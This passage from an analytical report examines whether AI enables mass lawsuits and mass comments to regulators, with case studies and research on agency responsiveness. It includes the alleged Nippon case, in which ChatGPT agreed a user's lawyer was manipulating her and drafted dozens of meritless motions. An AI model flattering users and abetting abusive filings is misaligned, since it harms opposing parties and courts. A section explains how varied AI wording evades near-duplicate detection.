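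Companies that sue over debts seldom have to wear anyone down, because most defendants never respond and the court issues a *default judgment* against them, whatever the facts. Where figures existed, this happened in more than 70 percent of debt suits, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Effects of Debt Lawsuits on Civil Courts—and Consumers—Obscured by Lack of Data* (2020). The Debt Collection Lab reports that in Oregon only 4 percent of the people sued take part in their case. Some defendants do not recognise the company suing them. In many states, according to The Journalist's Resource, defendants must file a formal written answer by a tight deadline and can't simply turn up. An interviewee told GBH (2026) that in Massachusetts the official in charge of an undefended case mostly "rubber stamps" the creditor's request. Interest of 12 percent a year then accrues on the judgment.

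Many of these debts are genuine, and a claim that ends in default may be correct, but probably nobody checked it. In several states about half of the suits have been for less than $2,000, so a lawyer could easily cost more than the debt.

State courts are showing some strain. The National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* reports that cases brought by sellers and creditors rose from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000 in 2025 across twelve states and territories. In a slightly different group of states, courts also began to close fewer cases relative to the number they received, after several years of catching up. David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, said that courts were "choking on these cases" in The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026).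 The state data are preliminary, but they are better evidence of overload from a few heavy filers than anything in the federal records.

There is little evidence that AI is responsible for the growth in filings. The National Center for State Courts suspects that AI is partly behind the growth in contract cases, but those filings rose by 21 percent in 2022, a year that was almost over when ChatGPT was released, and by only 15 percent in 2023. Georgetown Law reported that corporate filers use AI, but it gives no figures on how many do or how much more they file as a result.

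Engstrom gives a broader explanation, that technology lets debt buyers analyse large batches of accounts and make money from smaller balances than before. That could involve machine learning, but it doesn't require a chatbot. A debt complaint is mostly a form with a name, an account and an amount, which ordinary software can fill in. Language models might help collectors more later in a case, by making it cheaper to answer the few defendants who fight back.

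Virginia and Washington passed laws in 2026 that make plaintiffs in debt cases document who owes the debt and how much, and make courts check the documents. The second requirement seems harder to meet, since researchers found that courts in California, Connecticut and Minnesota, which have similar rules, may not be examining the documents thoroughly. Los Angeles is trying AI for checking them. In early evaluations reported by the Pew Charitable Trusts, staff who reviewed claims with AI made 53 percent fewer errors and took a third less time than staff without it.

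### Campaigns with AI

No company is yet known to have used AI to run a large campaign of lawsuits against an opponent. The documented campaigns come from individuals without lawyers and involve only dozens of filings. Each is a small instance of concentrated use, but unlike in the solvent example, the side with fewer resources, a single person, is wearing down a company.

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) describes one such campaign in its lawsuit against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The following account is the insurer's allegation. A woman settled a disability claim with Nippon in January 2024 and wanted to reopen it a year later, but her lawyer told her that she couldn't. She showed his letter to ChatGPT, which agreed with her that he was manipulating her, and she fired him. ChatGPT then drafted a motion to reopen the case, followed by 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight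 notices and statements. After the judge refused to reopen the case, she added Nippon to a second lawsuit, in which she has filed 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof.

There were nearly ninety filings in total. Nippon wants $300,000 for its losses, including legal fees, according to The National Law Review, or roughly $3,400 per filing. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the judge to end the case, arguing that the people who misuse its product are responsible. If Nippon's account is accurate, a lawyer refused to do something pointless, and OpenAI's system did it when his client asked.

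A dispute over internet addresses comes closer to an organised campaign. In May 2025 a man without a lawyer sued Verisign, which runs the registry for .com addresses, because he could not register names such as "a.com". The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting, in Part, Defendant Verisign, Inc.'s Motion for Attorney's Fees* (2025) records that he cited dozens of cases the judge could not find and raised the same rejected argument in at least thirteen filings. According to Verisign's lawyer, the man also said he had told five other people to sue and explained how AI could prepare the documents. Strom's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (2026) reports that at least two other plaintiffs have since sued Verisign. If the lawyer's account is right, recruiting other people got round the limits on what one litigant can file,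 much as the shared guides to suing in Vermont did.

TechSpot describes a Minnesota man who sued first without AI and then with it. A court dismissed his handwritten complaint against his ex-wife, her lawyer and a judge within a month. Three months later he returned with a typed complaint, written with help from ChatGPT and Claude, and 50 additional filings. Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, reports that a disbarred Florida lawyer filed more than 70 documents before an appeals court stopped him.

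### Duties, costs and penalties

The recipients of these filings had little choice but to deal with them. Verisign had already defeated the argument its opponent kept repeating. But when he said he would ask for a default judgment unless it responded within four days, its lawyers wrote another reply, because losing by default would have been far worse than paying for the reply.

Responding to a filing also costs much more than making one. Verisign's lawyers charged between about $1,000 and $1,700 an hour. One defence lawyer told Strom that employment cases against people without lawyers, most of whom she suspects of using AI, cost 10 to 15 percent more than usual to defend. Another defence lawyer's opponents replied to her filings within an hour. Defence lawyers have some incentive to describe these cases as expensive, and a large employer could absorb a 10 to 15 percent increase.

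Penalties made up for only part of the damage. Verisign asked for $212,704 to cover five of its filings and got a little over $66,000, because the judge thought both the rates and the hours were excessive. More than half of the hours it claimed were spent on the request for payment itself. Its opponent appealed with a 456-page brief.

Rich litigants can treat penalties as a running cost. In 1996 a federal appeals court imposed $2.9 million in sanctions on the Church of Scientology. IRS records suggest that the church earned about $300 million a year in the early 1990s, and at that rate the sanctions equaled three or four days' income. The church said the records overstated its earnings, but even half that income would have covered the sanctions in about a week.

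### Campaigns that leave no record

Judges and reporters describe these campaigns because they are unusual, so the cases don't show how often mass filing works. Failures are probably missing, since few people write about fifty weak suits that a judge combined and dismissed in a month. Some of the most complete successes are probably missing too, because a town that drops a solvent ban after reading a draft complaint leaves no court record. Nobody knows whether more failures or more successes are missing.

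Even in the famous cases, some important facts came out almost by accident. The IRS kept its settlement with the church secret, and the public learned of the $12.5 million payment only when the press reported it four years later. The emails between DoorDash's lawyers and CPR became public because Alsup refused to seal them.

AI use is even easier to hide, because a company's lawyers would remove the signs that revealed it in the cases above. Those signs were invented cases and, in the Nippon dispute, a small scales-of-justice icon like those ChatGPT puts beside its headings.

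## Cases of mass and AI-written comments to regulators and legislatures

Mass comment campaigns are easier to check than lawsuits that never reach a courtroom, because each message carries a name and a reporter can ask that person whether they wrote it. In several recent campaigns, some of the people asked said they had not. These campaigns look like concentrated use of AI, since one organiser was behind many messages, but nobody has shown that AI wrote any of them. The best-confirmed use of AI, in comments on a US tax rule, seems to have been largely dispersed among separate users.

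### Net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, proposed repealing its *net neutrality* rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received about 22 million comments, and New York Attorney General Letitia James later found that around 18 million of them were fake. One college student had submitted millions, and another half a million came from Russian email addresses, according to *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a Fast Company article copied on QOSHE. The student wanted to keep the rules, while the broadband industry had funded a campaign for repeal that relied on *lead generators*, companies that collect people's details for marketers. James fined lead generators that had together impersonated millions of real people.

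Producing the fake comments did not require a language model. Simple software can invent names, the lead generators already had lists of real ones, and short, repetitive comments were enough to inflate the count. The fakes probably did not change the outcome, since the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in December 2017 as it had proposed. But they outnumbered the genuine comments by more than four to one, which made the totals useless as a guide to public opinion.

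Language models made it possible to word each fake comment differently, as the student Max Weiss showed by submitting such comments to a federal agency in 2019. An organiser still has to find, buy or steal real names and addresses.

### Gas heaters in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules meant to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electricity. The rules, described in Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, would have required zero-emission models to make up 30 percent of manufacturers' sales from 2027 and 90 percent by 2036. Manufacturers could still have sold gas models, but would have paid $100 for each gas furnace within the target and $500 for each one beyond it. The fees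 for water heaters would have been half as much. The district expected the cleaner air to prevent about 2,490 early deaths.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired the advocacy software firm CiviClick to generate opposition. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, the region's gas utility. He did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign or how much it cost, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation that exposed the campaign in February 2026.

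Klink and CiviClick had already described much of the campaign in a sponsored article in Campaigns and Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the firm had approached more than half a million people and generated over 20,000 messages. Klink said the firm had guaranteed its results in advance. When the district amended the rules halfway through the campaign, district staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version, so CiviClick ran a second round.

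One message for every 25 people approached is a plausible response rate, so the total alone doesn't suggest forgery. But anyone who wrote in both rounds would be counted twice. Even 20,000 separate people would be only about 0.1 percent of the district's population, too few to show what most residents wanted.

The emails did greatly change the count, however. South Coast AQMD's *Comment letters to the board committee* lists the letters the district received, many of them in batches marked as for or against. It doesn't name CiviClick, but two batches are far larger than the rest: 9,331 letters of opposition in March 2025 and 14,369 in June, three days before the vote. The batches from late December 2024 onwards total about 26,400 letters against the rules and 5,900 in favour. Without the two largest, only about 2,700 are against, so supporters would have led by roughly two to one. Supporters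 organised too, and at least 1,560 of their letters came through the Sierra Club, an environmental group.

### Checking who wrote the emails

The number of emails and the contents of some made the district's staff suspicious. One thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages also came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, though the platform may simply deliver its users' mail that way.

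The staff contacted 172 of the people named on the comments. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a letter and three said they knew nothing about one. According to QOSHE, a Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four more people, who all said they had not sent the emails. The Sierra Club supported the rules, so his results need more caution than the district's.

Five responses, three of them denials, are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were unauthorised. Even if the five people were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They were probably not random, since someone who had never heard of the letter might be more likely to answer than someone who remembered sending it. Some of those who denied sending an email may also have filled in an online form and forgotten about it, or not realised that it would email a regulator.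 The district said it could not draw a firm conclusion. The denials are good evidence that something went wrong with some of the emails, but they don't support the common description of all 20,000 as fake.

CiviClick denies sending any email without the person's consent. Klink told the Los Angeles Times that the campaign educated residents about costly rules the district had explained badly, and made it easy for them to contact the board.

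### Whether CiviClick used AI

CiviClick has advertised itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", so many headlines described the emails as AI-generated. Clevinger has since denied using AI for this campaign, though he told Takemura that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. According to the company, the tools ask supporters questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and write an email based on the answers. The company also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign.

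The sponsored article fits either account. Clevinger contrasted the standard form letters of other platforms with the "personalized 1-to-1 messages" of his own, but he didn't say how CiviClick produced them. Software can vary a message without a language model, for instance by shuffling sentences a person wrote. The district examined language patterns and metadata and found the emails suspect, but did not conclude that AI had written them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

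Even if CiviClick used AI, drafting was probably a small part of the work. The firm had to find people who lived in the right four counties, reach half a million of them and persuade some to respond, which Clevinger called "grueling work at times". An organiser willing to forge names could skip most of that work, with or without a language model.

### Whether the emails decided the vote

The board rejected the rules 7 to 5, then voted 7 to 4 to consider weaker options. Clevinger said his side had won by one vote, but if one of the seven opponents had switched, the vote would have tied, and two would have had to switch for the rules to pass.

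In the sponsored article, Klink said that CiviClick's work had "made the ultimate difference". After reporters began asking about the emails, he called the campaign one important part of a larger effort. Neither statement is very reliable, because he was promoting the company's work and then defending the campaign. Government Technology reports that agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, because most agenda items attract fewer than half a dozen comments. The insiders knew the board far better than outsiders do, but the article doesn't say which members they thought the emails had influenced.

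The board was also under pressure from the federal government. The day before the vote, Bill Essayli, the U.S. Attorney in Los Angeles, warned in a letter that he was ready to sue for an injunction, damages and penalties if the rules passed. He relied on a 2023 decision in which the Ninth Circuit struck down Berkeley's ban on gas hookups in new buildings (Nieves 2025, *Trump admin threatens to sue Calif. air regulators over gas heater plans*). Some members cited the threat as one reason they voted no, according to LAist's *Southern California air quality regulators reject plan*. A divided Ninth Circuit panel has since upheld a similar South Coast rule for other water heaters and boilers, according to CAA, an apartment owners' association on the losing side. The threat may therefore have been weaker than it looked, but the board couldn't have known that in June 2025.

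Officials in dozens of cities had also come out against the rules, persuaded by a coalition that included SoCalGas. The district's list of letters includes more than thirty cities but doesn't give their positions. Many board members are local politicians who would have to work with these officials again, so a mayor's letter very likely counted for more than an email from a stranger.

Members also talked about cost. Janet Nguyen, an Orange County supervisor, objected that the rules would make household appliances more expensive for ordinary people. In a statement from his office, *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025), V. Manuel Perez gave the burden on homeowners and small businesses as the reason for his vote. More than 200 people spoke for or against the rules at the meeting, and many of the opponents raised the same concern. Earthjustice,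 an environmental law group which supported the rules, blamed their rejection on an industry misinformation campaign in *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards*, months before anyone publicly questioned the emails.

These explanations overlap. CiviClick's messages were about household budgets, so a member who voted no because of cost may have taken the emails as a sign that voters cared about cost. Politicians are also unlikely to admit that an email campaign influenced them. Still, the lawsuit threat, the cities and the cost of the appliances could plausibly account for seven votes even without the emails. The campaign probably made it easier to vote no, but nobody has shown that it changed the result.

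In March 2026, twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate. *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club press release reprinted by CleanTechnica, describes their letter, which also covered a second campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. No formal investigation had begun by mid-March, and none seems to have been announced since. An investigator with legal powers could settle much of the dispute by obtaining CiviClick's records, which should show who agreed to what and which software wrote the messages.

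### The Bay Area and North Carolina

The Bay Area campaign was much smaller. A group called the Common Sense Coalition used another platform, Speak4, to send emails to board members of the regional air district while they considered pollution rules. The coalition is a project of the Bay Area Council, a business association whose members include Chevron and Phillips 66. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who said they had never sent the emails in their names, and one of them, Anthony Clewis, called his a forgery.

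Nichols, a former head of California's air pollution agency, wrote in the Los Angeles Times column *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* that there were dozens of comments. Ten denials among dozens of emails are proportionately much stronger evidence of a problem than three among 20,000. The evidence that the campaign used AI is weaker. Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but the coalition says its campaign didn't use any, and the newspaper corrected the column for stating that it did.

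In 2025, elected county commissioners in North Carolina received emails through CiviClick supporting a proposed gas pipeline. Two commissioners replied to people they took to be constituents and learned that these people had not sent the emails and knew nothing about them. E&E News first reported this, and Takemura cites its report. There is no public figure for how many of the emails were unauthorised, and no evidence that AI wrote them.

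In all three campaigns, the proven or alleged wrong is using people's names without permission. A law against AI-written comments wouldn't necessarily cover that, whereas a rule requiring consent would, whatever software the organiser used. An organiser who got everyone's consent and then had AI write each letter would be harder to object to. Legislators could still mistake the letters for a spontaneous outcry, but each would come from someone who agreed with it.

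AI can also let one person send many objections under their real name. Planning Magazine describes a British service that takes a citizen's objection to housing projects and automatically sends it to every project under review. The objection expresses the citizen's real opinion, but planning officers could receive it from someone who has never looked at the project.

### AI-written comments at the IRS

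The clearest evidence of AI-written comments comes from a rule the IRS proposed in August 2023 on transactions in digital assets, such as cryptocurrency. The proposal has 44,821 comments on the government's website. Most tax rules attract very little attention. *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Treasury and the IRS make these rules. Of ten rules that GAO picked at random, half drew eleven comments or fewer.

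Some commenters said they had used AI, and the auditors confirmed this by looking at the comments. Others complained that AI-written submissions were "spamming" the agency and would drown out their own concerns. Nobody knows how many of the 44,821 comments involved AI, because the IRS cannot identify those that did. As far as the report shows, this was dispersed use, in which members of the public used AI to write their own comments, although someone may have encouraged them.

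IRS officials told the auditors that the comments had not substantially changed the timetable and that they had enough staff at the time. The IRS issued the final rule in two parts, in July and December 2024. At five minutes each, reading 44,821 comments would take about 3,700 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. A team can manage that for one important rule, but the IRS could not do it for each of the 236 tax rules it proposed between January 2017 and March 2026.

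This was also a fairly easy test. The comments arrived in 2023, when language models were much weaker, and many evidently resembled each other, because software helped the IRS find duplicates. Agencies spend the most time answering new points. Officials said that agencies must consider and address unique comments whether or not AI generated them. If even a tenth of the comments had each raised a separate objection, answering them would have been about as much work as answering the solvent manufacturer's four thousand.

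Overlooking a comment may be getting riskier for agencies. Treasury and IRS officials reported that taxpayers have challenged tax rules in court more often over the past ten years, and that some have argued the agency did not deal with comments properly. The officials have responded by writing longer explanations. Some of the outside experts the auditors interviewed worried that well-funded parties use comments to prepare for lawsuits, the tactic Wagner described in 2010, before AI made long comments easy to write.

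The auditors recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for identifying, recording and dealing with mass comments, including those written with AI. Treasury disagreed, saying that its existing guidelines reflect extensive experience with mass comments and are deliberately flexible. The auditors answered that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on mass comments and that the agency rarely uses its software for finding duplicates.

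Treasury has a reasonable point about the law. The duty to consider a comment is the same whoever or whatever wrote it, so an agency could comply without knowing which comments came from AI. But Treasury's experience is mostly with form letters. When the IRS proposed rules for a clean hydrogen tax credit in December 2023, interest groups gave their members templates, and 29,989 comments came in. Officials who have handled a docket like that know how to deal with thousands of copies of a few letters, which is a different job from dealing with thousands of letters that share no wording.

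### Why varied wording defeats the software

Programs that look for near-duplicates usually compare wording. A common method breaks each comment into overlapping sequences of, say, three words. The similarity of two comments is then the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together:

similarity = shared sequences / all different sequences

Suppose a campaign's template has 200 words and no repeated phrases, so it contains 198 different three-word sequences. A supporter who changes one word in the middle alters three of them and leaves 195 intact. The two letters then share 195 of the 201 different sequences found in either, a similarity of 97 percent. Software that groups letters more than 80 percent similar will put them together, and an official can read one and answer both.

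Now suppose the campaign asks a language model to write a new letter for each supporter. One letter reads, "This fee will make a new furnace too expensive for my family." Another reads, "My parents live on a pension, and they can't pay extra when their heater breaks." The sentences raise the same objection but share no three-word sequence, so their similarity is zero. Lowering the threshold enough to group such pairs would also group unrelated letters.

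IRS officials told the auditors that AI writes a different comment for each person even when they are making the same point. Someone then has to read two such letters to discover that they need only one answer. Across 40,000 letters, the agency loses nearly all the time it used to save by grouping similar letters.

Newer software can compare comments by meaning instead of wording, and would probably group the furnace comment with the pension comment. As of January 2026, the IRS had no AI system for analysing comments on tax rules, and its lawyers said they would first have to assess whether using one would satisfy the law. Their caution is understandable, because grouping by meaning can hide an important objection. A comment might repeat the complaint about cost and add one sentence about an error in the agency's calculations. It would be grouped with the other cost complaints, but a court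 may later ask how the agency answered that sentence. The solvent manufacturer could exploit this by scattering its best objections among thousands of ordinary complaints.

Identical wording has also been useful as a warning. An official who receives 500 copies of one letter knows that somebody organised them and can ask who, but she has less reason to ask if all 500 letters are different. The North Carolina commissioners discovered a fake campaign without looking for one, and only because they replied to their mail.

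## Statistical studies of whether comments and lobbying change decisions

AI can distort a decision only if the decision responds to something that AI makes easier to produce, such as a large number of comments or comments that show expertise. Political scientists have tested what US agencies respond to, mostly using comments from before ChatGPT. Their results suggest that the number of comments alone has little effect on a federal agency's decisions and that detailed technical and legal argument has more. But these results are correlations, which are a poor guide to influence.

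### The number of comments

The Federal Communications Commission received over a million comments on its 2003 plan to let companies own more broadcasters in the same market. According to Mendelson (2012), 99.9 percent of them opposed the plan, but the commission kept to it.

That rule could have been an exception. *Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules and compared them with comments that companies and other organisations submitted in their own names. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019), a team member's summary of an earlier version, the researchers recorded what each comment requested on five points: who must comply, which substances the rule covers, what results it requires, when it takes effect, and how companies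 monitor and report. They then compared these requests with the changes between the draft and the final rule. Consistency between requests and changes was 42 percent for organisations' own comments and 26 percent for mass campaigns. In its published responses, the EPA referred to an organisation's comment 14 times on average and to a campaign three times.

Part of this gap may come from what people asked for. Supporters of regulation mostly campaigned for stricter rules, while regulated companies wanted lighter requirements or more time, and an agency can postpone a deadline more easily than it can redesign a rule. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the policy. The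 average campaign letter was also only 223 words long, which left the EPA little to answer.

*Policy Influence*, a chapter of the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord's research on pressure campaigns, argues against comparing form letters with technical comments. The Sierra Club's lawyers may write a long comment on a rule while its digital staff organise form letters about the same rule. The letters are meant to add political weight to the lawyers' arguments, so it is better to ask whether the whole coalition got what it wanted. Judge-Lord coded this for a random sample of rules and still found little evidence that campaigns directly helped.

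He did find evidence that campaigns might influence rules indirectly, through members of Congress. Members were more likely to get involved in a rule when advocacy groups ran a campaign on it, and coalitions with more members on their side did better. But the members who got involved sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, although public interest groups ran most of the campaigns. A company that used AI to stage a grassroots campaign might therefore gain more from it than environmental groups have.

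Officials can also use comment totals to defend a decision they have already made. E&E News' *Inside the oil industry’s efforts to sway regulatory comment periods* reports that in 2015 the head of the EPA cited the comments on a water rule when defending it before a hostile Senate committee. About 87 percent of the comments supported the agency, but about 90 percent had come from mass campaigns.

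### Comments on individual requirements

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) tracked individual legal obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, from the EPA's draft to the final rule, because a long rule may contain hundreds of requirements and most commenters care about only a few. They started with 786,197 comments from 2010 to 2022 and chose 36 rulemakings for close study, favouring those that had attracted a lot of attention. This left 70,075 comments they could analyse. GPT-5 extracted the obligations and judged which comments addressed each one, and other software measured how much the wording had changed. Fan and Yao checked samples of each step by hand.

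The 29 rulemakings that produced usable results contained 12,243 proposed obligations, of which only 168 drew five or more commenters. The EPA revised 69.0 percent of those 168, compared with 51.5 percent of the rest. When obligations were compared within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for those with five or more commenters, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, which is too uncertain to show that comments mattered.

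Differences between rules could explain the overall gap. Suppose comments have no effect, and agencies change 70 percent of the obligations in a contentious rule and 50 percent of those in a quiet one. If most of the heavily discussed obligations are in the contentious rule, they will still change more often than the others.

Based on the percentages, the EPA revised about 6,300 obligations, but commenters addressed only 684, so at least 89 percent of the revisions were to obligations that no comment in the sample addressed. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation didn't seem to matter much. The EPA revised 62.3 percent of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3 percent of those that at least one supported, a difference that could easily be chance.

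These results are better evidence about short comments than about expert ones. Only about a third of the comments in the 36 rulemakings were in a form that Fan and Yao could analyse directly, and organisations often put their detailed arguments in attachments. They recovered the text of 1,634 attachments, but many others are missing. If one of those was a long industry submission that led to a revision, the revision would look unprompted.

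Fan and Yao also found that organisations dominated the comments on 13 of the 15 heavily discussed obligations that received only editorial changes, but on 57 of the 100 that changed in substance. That seems to contradict the idea that organisations get bigger changes than individuals. But the government's data hid the organisations' names, so the researchers had to guess from the comments' titles which ones came from organisations. Under a stricter method, organisations dominated the comments on only four of the heavily discussed obligations, too few to draw a conclusion.

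### Technical and legal detail

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act and left seven agencies to write most of the detailed rules for banks and markets. For *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (2024), Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues collected all 264,709 public comments on these rules and matched 52,672 of them to 5,869 organisations whose finances they could look up.

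Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment. Twelve percent of commercial banks did so at least once, compared with 2 percent of credit unions and 0.2 percent of other non-profits. Carpenter and colleagues measured a comment's success by looking for phrases of ten or more words that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the draft. Among publicly traded companies that commented, larger ones had more success. To measure expertise, the researchers counted legal citations and terms from a dictionary of finance. Each additional legal citation was associated with about 14 more shared words.

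Expertise accounted for much of the link between a company's wealth and its success, while campaign donations and reported spending on lobbyists accounted for little. Non-profits with more volunteers did no better than those with fewer. If these patterns are causal, money influences rules mostly by paying for skilled drafting, the part of lobbying that AI can most easily supply.

The effect may be weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Longer comments usually contain more technical terms and more phrases that might appear in the rule, so length alone could produce some of the correlation. The measure of success also covers the final rule's preamble, where the agency explains its choices and answers comments, so an agency that repeated a company's argument in order to reject it could raise the company's score.

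Carpenter and colleagues checked for the second problem by reading the comments with the highest scores, and found that they had often led to real changes. One came from Occupy the SEC, a group that grew out of the Occupy Wall Street protests. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) closed an insider-trading loophole exactly as the group had suggested, which shows that commenters other than banks can succeed with a detailed proposal. An earlier study of SEC rules by Steven Rashin, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, found no correlation between an organisation's resources and its ability to get changes.

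An agency's citation of a comment does not show that the comment influenced the rule. Fan and Yao cite research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no responsive change in the text. The same caution applies to *Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026), a study of comments that members of Congress sent to the SEC from 2010 to 2022. The SEC cited longer comments more often, but it cited committee chairs and members of the majority party no more often than other members. This suggests that detail gets more attention than political rank, at least in the SEC's citations, which would not record a committee chair's phone call to the agency.

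Agencies have a legal reason to pay attention to detail in comments. EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* describes how the EPA's lawyers search comments for language suggesting that the sender may sue. Commenters seldom threaten to sue outright, but a precise legal objection is also a sign that they might.

### The evidence in comments on AI rules

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract and help classify the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society groups 2.3 times as many. One might expect businesses to cite the most evidence if they were trying to overwhelm regulators with expertise. Businesses mostly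 cited websites, while university comments cited research articles at about eight times the business rate.

Tran and colleagues conclude that their results give little support to the idea that public comments alone produce information capture. The results do show that businesses are not the only commenters who supply evidence in this field. But information capture, as Wagner described it, works through length and complexity, and comparing comments at equal length removes the effect of length. The researchers also excluded every attachment after the first, though a company trying to overwhelm an agency with detail might put much of its material in those later attachments. And many of the 40 proceedings were only requests for information, so companies had no final rule to challenge and less reason to prepare for a lawsuit.

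The "business" category also leaves out trade associations, which the study counted separately. These associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of individual businesses, so member companies may be leaving the legal argument to them.

The study can't show whether any of this evidence persuaded a regulator, because many of the proceedings have not led to a rule. It does suggest that citations will become a weaker sign of serious work. A language model can add thirty relevant papers to a comment in minutes, so an official who used to treat a long list of sources as a sign of expertise would have to check whether the papers support the argument.

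### Lobbying in Congress and in private meetings

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the best-known study of lobbying, found that the side with more resources did somewhat better, but the relationship was weak. One reason is that lobbyists work in coalitions, and a rich company often has poorer allies and rich opponents. Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues that Washington lobbyists had been working on, over four years from 1999. On about 60 percent of them, policy had not changed at all by the end.

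The result is less reassuring than it seems, because existing policy already reflects earlier contests. If wealthy groups won those contests, they now need only to prevent change, which is much easier than achieving it. The strength of the status quo helps a principal that wants to block something, as the solvent manufacturer does.

Newer studies of private meetings with officials find stronger effects. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee studied lobbying of the White House budget office, which reviews major rules before agencies issue them. According to a summary by Carpenter and colleagues, rules were more likely to change during this review when more business interests lobbied the office. Kinnard writes that the effect was stronger for wealthy business groups than for public interest groups.

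Share prices can be used to measure influence without relying on the wording of a rule. If investors learn that a rule is more favorable to a bank than they had expected, the bank's shares should rise at once. Libgober and Carpenter (2018), in *Lobbying with Lawyers*, used price movements within a single day to study banks that had commented on Federal Reserve rules. In a later study by Libgober, which Kinnard also describes, companies that had lobbied the Federal Reserve before it released a rule had unusual share-price gains worth tens of billions of dollars. The gains were associated mainly with meetings and much less with comments. But companies with the most at stake are also the most likely to ask for a meeting, so meetings may not have caused all of the gain.

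Large banks had more access than small ones when the Federal Reserve drafted a rule on debit card fees. Its officials met individually with Bank of America, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo, but not with any small bank, according to Carpenter and colleagues. The small banks' association asked for a separate tier of fees to protect its members, but the Federal Reserve did not adopt one.

The weak results for lobbying money may also come from incomplete data. *Lawyers as Lobbyists* (Libgober and Carpenter 2024) explains that exceptions in US disclosure law let many of the most powerful advocates describe their work as lawyering, so it never appears in the lobbying figures. A company could spend heavily on influencing an agency and still look inactive in a study that used those figures.

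### Why correlations mislead

Groups choose where to lobby, and the choice can make useless lobbying look effective. Suppose comments have no effect. A trade association faces 50 friendly proposals, on which it gets its way 70 percent of the time, and 50 hostile ones, on which it gets its way 20 percent of the time. If it comments on 40 of the friendly proposals and 10 of the hostile ones, it wins 30 of those 50 cases, or 60 percent. It wins only 15 of the 50 cases where it stays silent, or 30 percent, so commenting seems to double its success rate. If it instead comments on 40 hostile proposals and 10 friendly ones, the two rates are reversed, and commenting seems to halve its success rate.

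Judge-Lord thinks this problem may affect his own results, because groups may decide whether to run a campaign partly based on their chances of winning. If they turn to the public mainly when they expect to lose, the data could show little benefit from campaigns even if they help.

Agencies also anticipate objections. An official who expects the solvent industry to sue over a two-year deadline may propose five years instead. The industry then has no reason to request a change, so a study that compares the draft with the final rule records no influence, even though the fear of a lawsuit more than doubled the deadline. Kinnard cites research showing that interest groups have significant influence before the agency publishes anything.

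In the extreme case, a group persuades an agency not to propose a rule at all. This is probably the most valuable outcome for a company facing regulation, but none of these methods can detect it because a rule that was never proposed has no comments and appears in no dataset of rules. The studies of comments therefore give a reasonable picture of what changes a draft, but they may badly underestimate how much organised interests shape policy as a whole.

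### Expert submissions on every rule

If the number of comments has little influence on agencies and detailed argument has more, a million AI-written form letters are less of a threat to a federal agency than a system that can write one good technical comment on every rule. US agencies finalised more than 3,000 rules in 2023, and few organisations can afford experts to follow more than a handful. Nobody addressed about 94 percent of the proposed obligations in Fan and Yao's sample. A person or organisation with capable AI could write a specific, well-referenced objection to each one.

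How much influence this would give commenters depends on why agencies respond to expertise. They may respond because a good comment tells them something they did not know. A language model can find an error in a published cost estimate, but it can't supply a factory's real costs or a bank's trading records unless the company shares them. Regulated companies hold most of that information, so they would benefit more than an outside group with the same AI.

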